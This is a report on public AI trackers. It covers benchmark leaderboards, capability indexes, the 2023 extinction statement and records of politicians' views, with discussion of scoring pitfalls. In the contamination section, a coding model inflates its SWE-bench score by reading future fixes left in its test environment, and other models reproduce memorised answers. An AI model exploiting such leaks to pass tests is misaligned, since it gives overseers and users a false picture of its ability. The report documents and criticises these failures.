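# Public trackers of AI capabilities, lab leaders' statements and politicians' positions on AI risk

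## What a public AI tracker is and where the genre came from

A public AI tracker is an open record of one subject in artificial intelligence. Its entries are dated and sourced, and its makers intend to keep it current. Some trackers cover AI models' test results, some cover what the heads of AI companies have said about the technology's dangers, and some cover what politicians say about AI and how they vote on it. One forerunner, a list of published predictions about human-level AI, dates from 2012, but the collections of leaders' and politicians' views have mostly appeared since 2023.

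In this report, a frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. Coding, as social scientists use the word, means assigning a statement or document to a category or score under a written rule, not programming.

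### The working parts

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in machine learning, runs a database of more than 3,500 models that clearly illustrates all the parts of a tracker. The scope is the rule for what belongs. Epoch flags a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, gathered many academic citations, had over a million monthly users, mattered historically or cost more than a million dollars to develop. Each entry is one model, with fields such as the amount of computation used to train it. The source is the developer's own publication if there is one. If not, Epoch's staff estimate the figure, for instance from the hardware and the length of training, and explain how in a note. They then grade the record as "Confident" (accurate within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within a factor of 10) or "Speculative" (within a factor of 30). The display is a chart that marks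 speculative points with a small question mark. Epoch runs an automated search for new releases every week and publishes an e-mail address for reporting mistakes.

A tracker's rule for which models to include can change what its charts seem to show. Epoch calls a model "frontier" if it ranked among the ten largest by training computation when it came out, a threshold that rises over time. It calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than a fixed 10^23 arithmetic operations. As hardware gets cheaper, the number of large-scale models will go up even in a year when the frontier doesn't advance.

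When a tracker records statements rather than numbers, its results depend heavily on the rule for coding them. For example, Stuart Armstrong converted each entry in the 2012 list of predictions into a single "median date". Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered the list for the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *AI timeline prediction data* sets out Armstrong's full rule, which was to take the midpoint of any range and to take the year itself where the speaker gave it a 50% likelihood. He also released a copy of the data without his estimates and urged others to recode it using criteria fixed in advance.

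AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, did roughly that. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* records one or both of two dates for each statement: the latest year at which the speaker implied that human-level AI was still less likely than not, and the earliest year at which they implied it was more likely than not. The medians were 2033 and 2037. Armstrong's coding of the same edited list gave 2030. Some of the difference comes from phrasing. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" probably means much the same thing as someone who expects it "within about 100 years", but a midpoint rule can put their predictions fifty years apart.

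AI Impacts also cut the list from 95 predictions to 65. It removed survey results that the list had treated as one person's view, duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that seemed to come from biased collection. The mean of Armstrong's dates moved from 2040 to 2046, while the median stayed the same. The deleted entries remain on a separate sheet, most with a reason for their removal, so readers who disagree can restore them.

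### Different subjects, different evidence

The evidence for a claim about what a model can do is a test result. Epoch AI (2024) opened its benchmarking hub that November with two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from a collection of high-school competition mathematics. Epoch ran the tests itself because, it said, people in the field often rely on developers' claims about their own models. In principle, anyone with the same model, questions and settings can repeat the tests.

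An interview can't be repeated, so a record of what a company leader thinks needs the exact words, the date, the setting and enough of the passage to preserve the sense. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying in January 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". In his next sentence he said that he worried more about accidental misuse in the short term. A tracker that kept only the first sentence would be accurate but misleading. Dates matter just as much. On the same page, Yoshua Bengio, an academic pioneer of the field, in 2018 dismisses runaway AI scenarios as unrealistic, and in May 2023 argues that disagreement among experts is itself a reason to act. AI Impacts warns of strong selection bias in which people and which statements such pages quote.

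AI Impacts found some evidence of how large that bias can be when it compared predictions people had volunteered in public with surveys of similar groups. The surveys tended to give later dates for human-level AI, by roughly a decade. The gap appeared in only about half of the surveys, and AI Impacts offers it as a ballpark figure, but it fits the suspicion that people are more likely to volunteer a prediction when it is startling.

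Tracking politicians' statements raises the same problems, and trackers also have to consider what politicians do. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* describes how Anusha Mathur, an editor at that Washington news outlet, used public statements and proposed bills to classify 256 members in 2026 as critical of AI, positive or mixed. She then e-mailed every member to ask whether the label was right. She had labelled Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat, as critical because he had said he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare. She moved him to mixed after he replied with a statement that praised innovation as well as naming dangers. Such exchanges left the critical group with about a dozen fewer Democrats. Only one Republican office asked for a change. Asking politicians to check their own entries is good practice, but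 it can also shift a label from what they said unprompted towards how they would like to appear.

Votes are another kind of evidence, and they can contradict a politician's public statements. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, scored members of Congress on their public statements about AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) A reader who had recently started working in policy replied that a politician can profess concern about a problem and vote against every bill that addresses it.

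### Databases, reports, snapshots and campaign pages

Epoch's list of models is a live database whose contents change from week to week, so a figure from it should be cited with the date it was looked up. Periodic reports such as Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, fix their figures in each edition. AI Index (2018) "refreshes last year's metrics", which it lists as the first of its two aims, and the 2017 edition still has its own page at Stanford HAI, the university institute that now hosts the series. Readers can compare editions, but the figures may be many months old.

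The LessWrong post is a snapshot rather than a tracker, because nobody has committed to maintaining it, though its data may be as good as a tracker's on the day of publication. Its author spent a few hundred dollars having Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's statements and GPT-4o score them. The search found no substantial quotations for 151 members. The author cautioned that politicians change their opinions constantly, and estimated that rerunning the code would cost about $300.

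A campaign page presents evidence selected to persuade the reader to act. ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* quotes a statement that hundreds of experts signed in 2023 and shows portraits of famous signatories, including Altman. A "Take Action" button appears beside the portraits, under a claim that prohibiting superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can prevent the risk. The quotation is genuine, but the statement does not propose a prohibition, and a hurried reader could easily think Altman had endorsed one.

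### From lists of predictions to databases of models

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts*. A donation then paid for a better website (MIRI, *An improved “AI Impacts” website*, 2015), and the group opened its blog on 9 January 2015. In *The AI Impacts Blog*, Grace (2015) described the project as something like a short encyclopedia: a growing collection of pages, each on one question or body of evidence, which she and Christiano planned to keep revising. AI Impacts (2015) published the edited list of predictions that May.

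In June 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took the next step by launching its AI Progress Measurement project to record what machines could already do. Eckersley wrote in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project* that the motive was to find out the ratio of hype to real progress. EFF thought there was no good single place to look up the best results on well-specified tests, so its staff collected results from blog posts, review articles and other people's websites, and took the rest from research papers.

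*AI Progress Measurement (Archived)* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) arranged its material in three layers. A "problem" is an ability, such as recognising what is in a picture. A "metric" is one way of measuring that ability, usually a benchmark, and a "measurement" is one system's score on one date. For ImageNet, a well-known photograph-labelling contest, the winning error rate in the table falls from 28% in 2010 to just over 2% in 2017. One 2015 entry has "withdrawn" in place of the system's name, an early example of correcting a record without erasing it. The project was active only during 2017, but trackers still usually follow its structure of task, test and dated score.

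Stanford announced the first AI Index on 30 November 2017. *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (Stanford News, 2017) compared it to gross domestic product and the S&P 500 as a gauge of a whole field. The index tracked at least 18 measures, including papers, course enrolments, start-ups and media mentions, along with technical results in areas such as speech recognition. Yoav Shoham, the computer scientist who conceived it, said that without such data people were "flying blind" when discussing AI. He also admitted that the first edition relied heavily on US data. A year later, the AI Index attributed this to a shortage of partners abroad.

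Papers with Code, which began in 2018, worked on a much larger scale. Taylor (2018) recalled in *State of Deep Learning and Major Advances* that he and Robert Stojnic had "hacked together" a site that linked research papers to their code. Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (2019) reported that by February 2019 the site had added more than 500 leaderboards, which rank systems by benchmark score. The original site shut down in July 2025, and *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes a revival under the same name.

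Epoch AI's database started in 2021 with *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, which covered 139 systems and recorded how many adjustable numbers, or parameters, each one had. Jaime Sevilla and his two co-authors conceded that their selection favoured academic papers, work in English and systems they found impressive. They offered $5 for every mistake found or system added, up to a total of $600. By October 2023, the list had passed 700 notable models, according to *Announcing Epoch's newly expanded Parameters, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (Rahman, Sevilla Molina and colleagues, 2023).

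These projects reused one another's data. The EFF merged in results from an older website called Are We There Yet?, Stanford took some of its data from the EFF, and Epoch has drawn on both the EFF's project and Papers with Code. Two trackers that agree on a number may therefore have taken it from the same source.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. The statement's single sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included the heads of three frontier developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed and said that staff had verified signatories by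 e-mail or personal contact.

The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept the statement to 22 words, to unite people who disagreed about the nature of the danger and about remedies. An open letter that the Future of Life Institute had organised two months earlier drew few signatures from the leading laboratories. In The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that a long list of possible interventions would have diluted the message. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* gives the further aim of creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously.

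This was unusually convenient material for anyone building a record of opinions, because it had fixed wording, one date and a checked list of names, including a sitting member of Congress, Ted Lieu. But a signature gives no probability or preferred policy, and a missing name may mean disagreement or just an unanswered e-mail. The list also goes out of date. It has Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist of OpenAI, whereas ControlAI introduces him as the founder of another company, SSI. A tracker therefore has to store the post a person held at the time along with the signature.

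Collections of leaders' statements and records of politicians' positions became more common over the following three years. The statement probably helped by showing publicly that company heads would discuss extinction, but Congress was also producing more to record. A House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats issued 85 recommendations at the end of 2024, and by August 2026 the law firm Steptoe was maintaining a regular *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

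### Builders and their purposes

Research institutes, companies, campaign groups, journalists and private individuals have all built trackers, and what they wanted to know has shaped what they included. The founders of Papers with Code wanted researchers to publish their code, so they left out papers without it. Taylor reported that about 12% of the roughly 60,000 papers they had processed by the end of 2018 had code. The rule suited people who wanted to reuse software, but it made the site a poor census of research. The EFF wanted early warning of legal and political questions, so Eckersley and Nasser included problems that had no benchmark yet.

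The law firm Steptoe summarises active federal bills and sorts them by whom they would protect or restrict, because its clients need to know which rules may soon apply to them. Someone studying a senator's record would also want to see the bills that failed.

A tracker's purpose matters most when it collects quotations, because there are far more of them than a page can hold. The newsletter Obsolete compiled technology executives' remarks to test the accusation that talk of extinction is a Big Tech conspiracy. It therefore included the heads of the largest companies, among them Jeff Bezos, who thought AI more likely to save people than to destroy them, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who compared the workings of a robot to those of a microwave oven. The related essay, *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy*, concludes that most chief executives of the big technology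 firms, including Microsoft's, play the risk down. ControlAI's page, which features Turing Award winners and worried lab heads, gives the opposite impression of the same industry. The quotations in both can be accurate, and much depends on whom the builder counts. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer both signed the 2023 statement, but a tally of chief executives leaves them out.

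## Benchmark databases and leaderboards

Most trackers of AI capability are tables of benchmark scores. Some are leaderboards for a single test, while benchmark databases collect results from many tests so that readers can follow a model across them. One model can get very different scores on the same test depending on who runs it and how.

### From a model's release to a point on a chart

When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it reported a score of 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI ran the test itself and got 71.7%. Epoch's Benchmarking Hub lists its own figure, which required many choices to produce.

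Epoch AI started with the GPQA Diamond test because it was convenient, many researchers already used it, and no model was yet close to full marks. It prioritizes leading releases from the main laboratories, tests only the versions tuned for conversation, and cannot test models that their developers keep in-house.

It also needed a harness, which is the software, prompts and tools through which a model takes a test. Epoch uses Inspect, a free testing program from the UK government. For GPQA Diamond, Epoch prompts the model to reason step by step but gives it no worked examples. Epoch leaves the temperature, which sets how random the model's word choices are, at the developer's default. A model may therefore answer the same question differently each time, so Epoch runs most models through the whole test 16 times.

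The grading software accepts only responses that contain "Answer:" followed by a letter. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, but Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% because it often didn't use this format. A low score can therefore mean that a model knows little chemistry or that it failed to follow an instruction, and readers need the transcripts to tell which.

Epoch now keeps those transcripts, including the prompt, response and score for every question, according to *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025). It also links each result to information about the model, such as its release date and sometimes the amount of computation used to train it. Readers can open most of the transcripts after solving a CAPTCHA, which keeps out bots that might copy the questions into a future model's training data.

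The chart shows each result as a point with a bar extending one standard error to either side. For R1, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test having only 198 questions, so more runs would barely reduce it. Doubling the bar gives the usual 95% range, which for R1 is roughly 65% to 78%. Two models a few points apart may well be equally good.

### Testing, copying and voting

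Few organisations can afford to run every test on every model. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks that the Epoch Capabilities Index combines into a single score for each model. Epoch runs 13 of them itself, counting old and new versions separately, and takes results for others from outside leaderboards. It records the source of each outside result but acknowledges that it knows less about how those results were produced.

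Copying scores seems riskiest when developers have tested their own models. Epoch AI checked such scores on GPQA Diamond by comparing them with results from its own runs, using one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's run (%) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
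| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch's, and the average excess across the seven is about one point. Mistral's score came from a third party that the company endorsed. None of the differences between the reported scores and Epoch's was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. However, the test could have missed small overstatements, because it would have flagged a score only if the developer had overstated it by at least four to six points.

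Much larger gaps occur. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while 16 runs by Epoch AI averaged 55%. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but could not say which ones, because people who publish scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

OpenAI announced o3-mini with two scores on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. One was 10% or less and the other at least 25%. A commenter in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong discussion, reported that Epoch's own run scored 11%, and was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher performance from the model. If so, a tracker that copied the higher score would have reported performance that nobody outside OpenAI could get.

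ARC Prize, a foundation that sets puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, keeps verified and self-reported scores on separate boards. For the official board, it tests every model through its public API with the same system prompt. A community board accepts self-reported scores from systems with custom software. The foundation warns against reading those scores as progress towards AGI, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

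SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair 500 real faults in open-source software, has a similar split. Its full leaderboard is open to any system, from a simple loop around a model to one that makes several attempts and reviews them. The maintainers added a "bash only" leaderboard for people who want to compare the models alone.

LMArena ranks models by visitors' votes rather than by an answer key. A visitor to its website types a request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. LMArena turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players, where the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one would beat the other. This works for requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a poem or a difficult e-mail. But it measures what visitors prefer, and a visitor may well prefer a confident, attractively laid-out reply whose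 mistakes are hard to spot.

### One model, two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newest test, puts a model in small games without instructions, and the model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize takes the number of actions used by the second-best of ten first-time human players, divides it by the number the model used, and squares the result, up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1% for that level. A model that solved every level but always took 26% more actions than the human would score about 63%.

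On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two official scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, for $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, for $19,000. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

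Keeping that earlier work mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On runs where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and was more than three times as fast.

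OpenAI had raised the issue in July, when its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Sol reached 38.3% with two settings switched on in OpenAI's own interface, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI called the gain a tripling in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but a rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so the company was probably measuring from a different baseline.

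François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, replied that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed. He would allow general settings available to every customer, as long as the settings and cost were clearly reported. A test with Duke University had already shown the danger of harnesses built for a specific task. With a harness built by hand for a particular game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one.

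The Standard harness is the better guide for comparing developers, because every model works under the same conditions. The score with memory switched on is the better guide to what a paying customer could get out of Astra. A comparison that spread in September wrongly mixed the two, setting Astra's 99.9% with memory against Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, and TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had done the same. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. With memory switched on, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol 38.3%, although the figure for Sol is OpenAI's own.

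ARC Prize now explains both harnesses beside the results on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. A tracker that copies the scores should include the harness in each entry's name, because a footnote is easily lost when someone reposts a chart.

### Settings and software changes

Smaller differences in set-up also affect scores. According to The Decoder, Epoch compared four popular programs for running benchmarks. For GPQA Diamond, one set the temperature to 0, another to 0.5 and another to 1. The same model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration, a difference as large as many of the gaps between rival models.

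Testers sometimes use a wrong setting without knowing it. In November 2025 Epoch disclosed that a bug in its code had run GPT-5 at "medium" reasoning effort when its staff had asked for "high". The mislabeled score would not have looked odd to a reader, because it was plausible for GPT-5.

Deliberate improvements can mislead as well. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records in a dated list of changes that on 12 February 2026 Epoch upgraded the harness and raised the token limits for its runs of the benchmark, and that models' scores rose significantly. Epoch gave the new set-up a new version number, retested the main models and took the older results off the default chart. If it had continued the old line, the chart would have shown an apparent leap in ability caused by Epoch's own changes.

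Another difference, the number of problems used, turned out to be harmless. Epoch uses 484 of the 500 problems because 16 don't run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch calculated that its exclusions could shift a score by at most 3.2 points. GPT-5 Mini's score actually changed from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### Faulty questions and graders

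A wrong answer key penalises models that answer correctly, and this matters more as models improve. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI put a warning on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total was higher after people checked the flags, and the new edition of 12 June dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350.

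Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, but that was evidently not enough. Epoch kept the old edition available and lists scores on the two editions separately. This is the right approach, because a model's score can change between editions even if the model is unchanged.

OpenAI found similar flaws in SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create in 2024. Each problem in the benchmark pairs a bug report with tests that the model cannot see, and a fix counts as correct only if it passes all of them. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests required a function named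 `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the bug report.

OpenAI found defects in 59.4% of the problems it audited, but it audited only problems that its own model tended to fail, so that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. It found about 82 defective problems, or 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10% and, in a review of the benchmark, called it relatively low. Its page for the benchmark now carries the label "Flawed".

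OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. It reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that frontier models' scores on the public part of the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited the 731 tasks. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249 in a separate review, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

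Some of those faults inflate the models' scores, because the hidden tests cover so little that an incomplete repair can pass. To check whether SWE-bench Verified is too lenient, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, took repairs that the automatic grader had passed in Epoch's runs and showed them to four maintainers of the software. The maintainers would have rejected many of them, as METR reports in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program.) The sample was small, covering three of the benchmark's 12 software projects and 95 of its 500 problems. Still, the result is a good reason not to read a score of 80% as meaning that a model can do 80% of a programmer's repairs.

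### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to it because its bugs and their fixes come from public websites that AI developers use for training.

OpenAI first noticed the problem in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff had judged almost impossible from the description. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it.

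OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 varied its approach over 15 turns to draw out anything they had memorised. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. The experiment shows that all three had already seen some of the material, but it did not measure how much this raised each model's score, so nobody can correct the old scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

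A model can also find the answers during the test. A coding model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench until a developer noticed that its test environment contained the full history of each software project, including future fixes. The model had been reading those fixes, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Epoch's set-up deletes the later history and cuts off network access to prevent this.

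Training on a test's style is harder to detect than training on its contents. Claude Opus 5 was developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format had become public, and it scored nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed this to better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that score with results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles. On Witness, Opus 5 improved far less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it did worse on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thought the pattern fitted training on puzzles of the same genre, but one private benchmark cannot show what data Anthropic used.

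Keeping benchmark questions secret helps, as long as the tracker's publisher discloses who can see them. Epoch disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI can read the questions and solutions for all but 50 of those. I know of no reason to assume that OpenAI has trained on them, but the arrangement should appear wherever a chart compares OpenAI's FrontierMath scores with a competitor's.

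### What developers choose to show

Trackers that copy scores depend on what developers publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of these releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark. The full collection, called Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 different benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

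Fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks were common to three or more developers. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. A table built from such announcements will be mostly empty. The gaps are unlikely to be random, since a company has little reason to advertise a test on which its model did badly. An average of the available scores will therefore tend to favour developers who choose carefully which results to publish.

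A tracker that copied developers' labels would also file the same test under different abilities for different companies. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have all put it under "reasoning".

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress. Their strongest evidence is that developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results. But the fragmentation also has an innocent explanation. All 12 of the strategic planning tests collected came out in 2025, when developers were starting to sell systems that carry out long tasks, and new tests take time to spread. The study also left out the longer technical documents that accompany many releases, where trackers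 will find more scores in common.

Selective reporting can distort a leaderboard even when its operator collects all the data. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that a handful of companies could test many unreleased versions of a model on LMArena and withhold the scores they did not like. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. The best of many noisy scores tends to be inflated, even if the versions are identical. If each of 27 identical versions had a standard error of ten rating points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

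The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's contests. The 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received 29.7%. This data is valuable because it shows developers what voters ask for and which replies they like.

LMArena replied that any developer could submit as many versions as it wanted, and that it published ratings only for publicly released models. This answers part of the criticism, because new votes on a public model will gradually correct a rating that came from luck. They won't remove the advantage of having picked the one candidate out of 27 that most pleases the site's visitors. Meta had shown how much that can matter in April 2025, when it advertised a very high rating for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower. A leaderboard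 could deal with most of this by publishing the number of versions each developer tried.

### When a benchmark stops separating models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences are mostly noise. This can now happen within months. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had scored 99.9% in the more generous harness, and OpenAI described the benchmark as saturated on the model's launch page. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so the benchmark was not saturated there.

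The same page lists Astra at 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. After Epoch's corrections, that tier has 43 problems, two of them public, which leaves 41 for the official score. Each is worth 2.4 percentage points, so 98% means Astra missed one. A model with 95% would have missed two, which is too small a difference to rank the models on.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark is not always 100%. The best results on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could have meant that progress in programming had slowed. OpenAI examined the failures and found that many of the remaining problems were defective. Scores alone don't show whether ability has plateaued or the test has stopped measuring it, so someone has to read a sample of the wrong answers.

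Trackers should keep saturated benchmarks and label them as saturated, because they still have uses. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* shows best scores of 99% on ARC-AGI-1, 96% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. GPT-5, the leading model of August 2025, scores 66%, 10% and 22% on the same three. The tests are no longer much help in determining which of the newest models is best, but they still distinguish those models from their predecessors and can show when a small or cheap model matches last year's leader.

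Epoch's other response has been to add harder tests. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that the hub had gained nine benchmarks in June and another 13 since. Epoch had also launched MirrorCode, a benchmark developed with METR in which models rebuild real programs from scratch, working for up to weeks at a time. The best score was 56%. Epoch was also recruiting a researcher to write critical reviews of benchmarks, which seems overdue given what the 2026 audits found.

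Replacing benchmarks keeps a tracker informative about the newest models, but it interrupts the record of progress over time. A developer's best score may be 98% on the old benchmark and 56% on the new one, even though its model has not become worse. The two scores belong on separate charts, or at least on separate lines with a visible break.

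## Capability indexes and time-horizon charts

No single benchmark stays informative for long, so a chart covering several years of AI progress has to combine results from different tests. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The leading examples are Epoch AI's index and METR's time-horizon chart. Both show a fairly smooth rise, but every point is a statistical estimate, and some of the choices behind the estimates affect them greatly.

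### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

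score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) and WeirdML (slope 0.08). A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar strength better, but over a narrower range of capability.

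Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A computer searched for the values that best reproduced all the scores. The search used no release dates or information about training, so the method did not assume the upward trend in the results.

The method can compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other results connect them. Suppose that three benchmarks all have a slope of 1. An old model was tested only on the easy and middle benchmarks and scored 50% and 20%, which makes the middle benchmark 1.39 units harder than the easy one. A new model was tested only on the middle and hard benchmarks and also scored 50% and 20%. The new model is therefore 1.39 units more capable than the old one, and the hard benchmark is 2.77 units harder than the easy one. The formula also predicts that the old model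 would score about 6% on the hard benchmark.

This example depends on the link provided by the middle benchmark. To ensure enough such links, Epoch leaves out any model without at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Scores near the extremes provide little information, because a model that gets 99% could be slightly or vastly too good for the test. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

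Before fitting, Epoch AI also rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing counts as zero, and raises scores on benchmarks with a known share of faulty questions. If a model has several results on one benchmark from different settings, Epoch uses the highest. The index therefore reflects a model's best results, which may be better than what a typical user gets.

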